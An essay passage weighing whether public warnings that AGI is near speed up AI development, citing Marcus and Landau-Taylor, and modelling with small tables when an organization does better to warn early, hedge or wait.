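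Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, argues that safety advocates who announced that AGI was near gave AI companies free publicity, helped make them rich, and helped convince the US government that it could not do without the technology. He gives the example of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who broke with Anthropic when it refused to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance or for drones with no human in control. OpenAI signed a contract instead. Marcus also fears that nobody will listen when real AGI arrives.

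Marcus doesn't show that safety advocates influenced Hegseth or any major investor, and these people had other sources. AI companies themselves advertise that AGI is near, as OpenAI did at the Astra launch, and they can show investors rapidly growing revenue. Marcus also argues that the near dates are wrong, but his argument about investors would be more serious if the dates were right, because extra money would then speed up systems that really were close to being dangerous. If AGI is still 30 years away, much of the money will just be wasted.

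The industry's early years provide more concrete evidence. Landau-Taylor recounts in *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* that DeepMind depended on the rationality community for its early funding. Its first investor, Peter Thiel, donated to the institute that became MIRI and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Jaan Tallinn was another important early investor. In 2017 Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI.

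Some of these people hoped that careful developers would build powerful AI first, and those who feared dangerous AI evidently belonged to the same circle as those eager to build it. But the evidence is about interest in powerful AI in general and does not show that a near date persuaded any of them. The $30 million is also tiny beside spending on AI capabilities, which one reader of the essay put at $200 billion. Early money can matter far more than its size suggests, but the industry no longer needs nonprofits to introduce it to investors.

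Governments may be a greater concern now. Landau-Taylor predicts that if advocates convince the US government that AI will decide the future of humanity, the government will develop AI for military use instead of stopping it. One commenter replied that people in AI safety had long known about this danger and had mostly avoided approaching the government because of it until a few years earlier. The two people who insisted on secrecy about short timelines in 2018 had a similar fear. Trump's reaction in September 2026 partly fits the prediction, since he answered calls for a slowdown by pointing to China. But he already favored rapid AI development, and he rejected the warnings, so they can't have convinced him that AGI was near.

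Even if warnings speed up AI, they may do more good than harm. If they brought dangerous AI forward from 60 months away to 54, the safety field would have to do about 11% more work each month to get as much done before it arrived. Warnings that attracted many new researchers could easily make that possible. Legislatures and treaty negotiators would find it harder to make up the lost time, because they can't finish six months sooner by hiring more staff.

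### Warning too early or too late

Late warnings also reduce trust, so waiting until the danger is obvious may not protect an organization's reputation. Lim and colleagues cite a study in which missed tornadoes, as well as false alarms, reduced people's trust in the National Weather Service. If the missed event is an AI catastrophe, the harm it causes may matter far more than the organization's reputation.

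Suppose that a warning given in time does 10 units of good. If the danger comes early, only a warning now will help. If it comes later, the organization can warn people at that point, but an earlier false alarm will have made them less responsive. The organization should warn now if the chance of early danger is above the figure on the right:

| How much a false alarm weakens the later warning | Chance of early danger that justifies warning now |
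|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 50% |

Nobody has measured how much public attention is lost after a false alarm about AI. If AI warnings resembled those in Lim and colleagues' tornado survey, the loss would be small, and even a slight chance of early danger would justify speaking up. If each false alarm reduced the public's attention by half, an organization that gave early danger a 20% chance would do better to wait.

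The organization can also warn people now and state the probability. One commenter on the 2025 essay, who expected dangerous AI soon and thought it would very probably kill everyone, objected that careful language doesn't produce urgent political action. The commenter was willing to accept the damage to their reputation if they were wrong.

Suppose that the commenter is partly right, and a hedged warning does only 8 units of good if the danger comes early. In return, a false alarm weakens the later warning by 10% instead of 50%:

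| Chance of early danger | Flat warning | Hedged warning | No warning until later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.5 | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| 90% | 9.5 | 8.1 | 1.0 |

The flat warning is better only if the chance of early danger is above two-thirds. Someone who believes the chance is 90% has good reason to be blunt, and stating that figure is enough. An organization that believes it is 30% but talks as if danger were certain would mislead its audience, and in this example it would also do less good than if it had said nothing until later.
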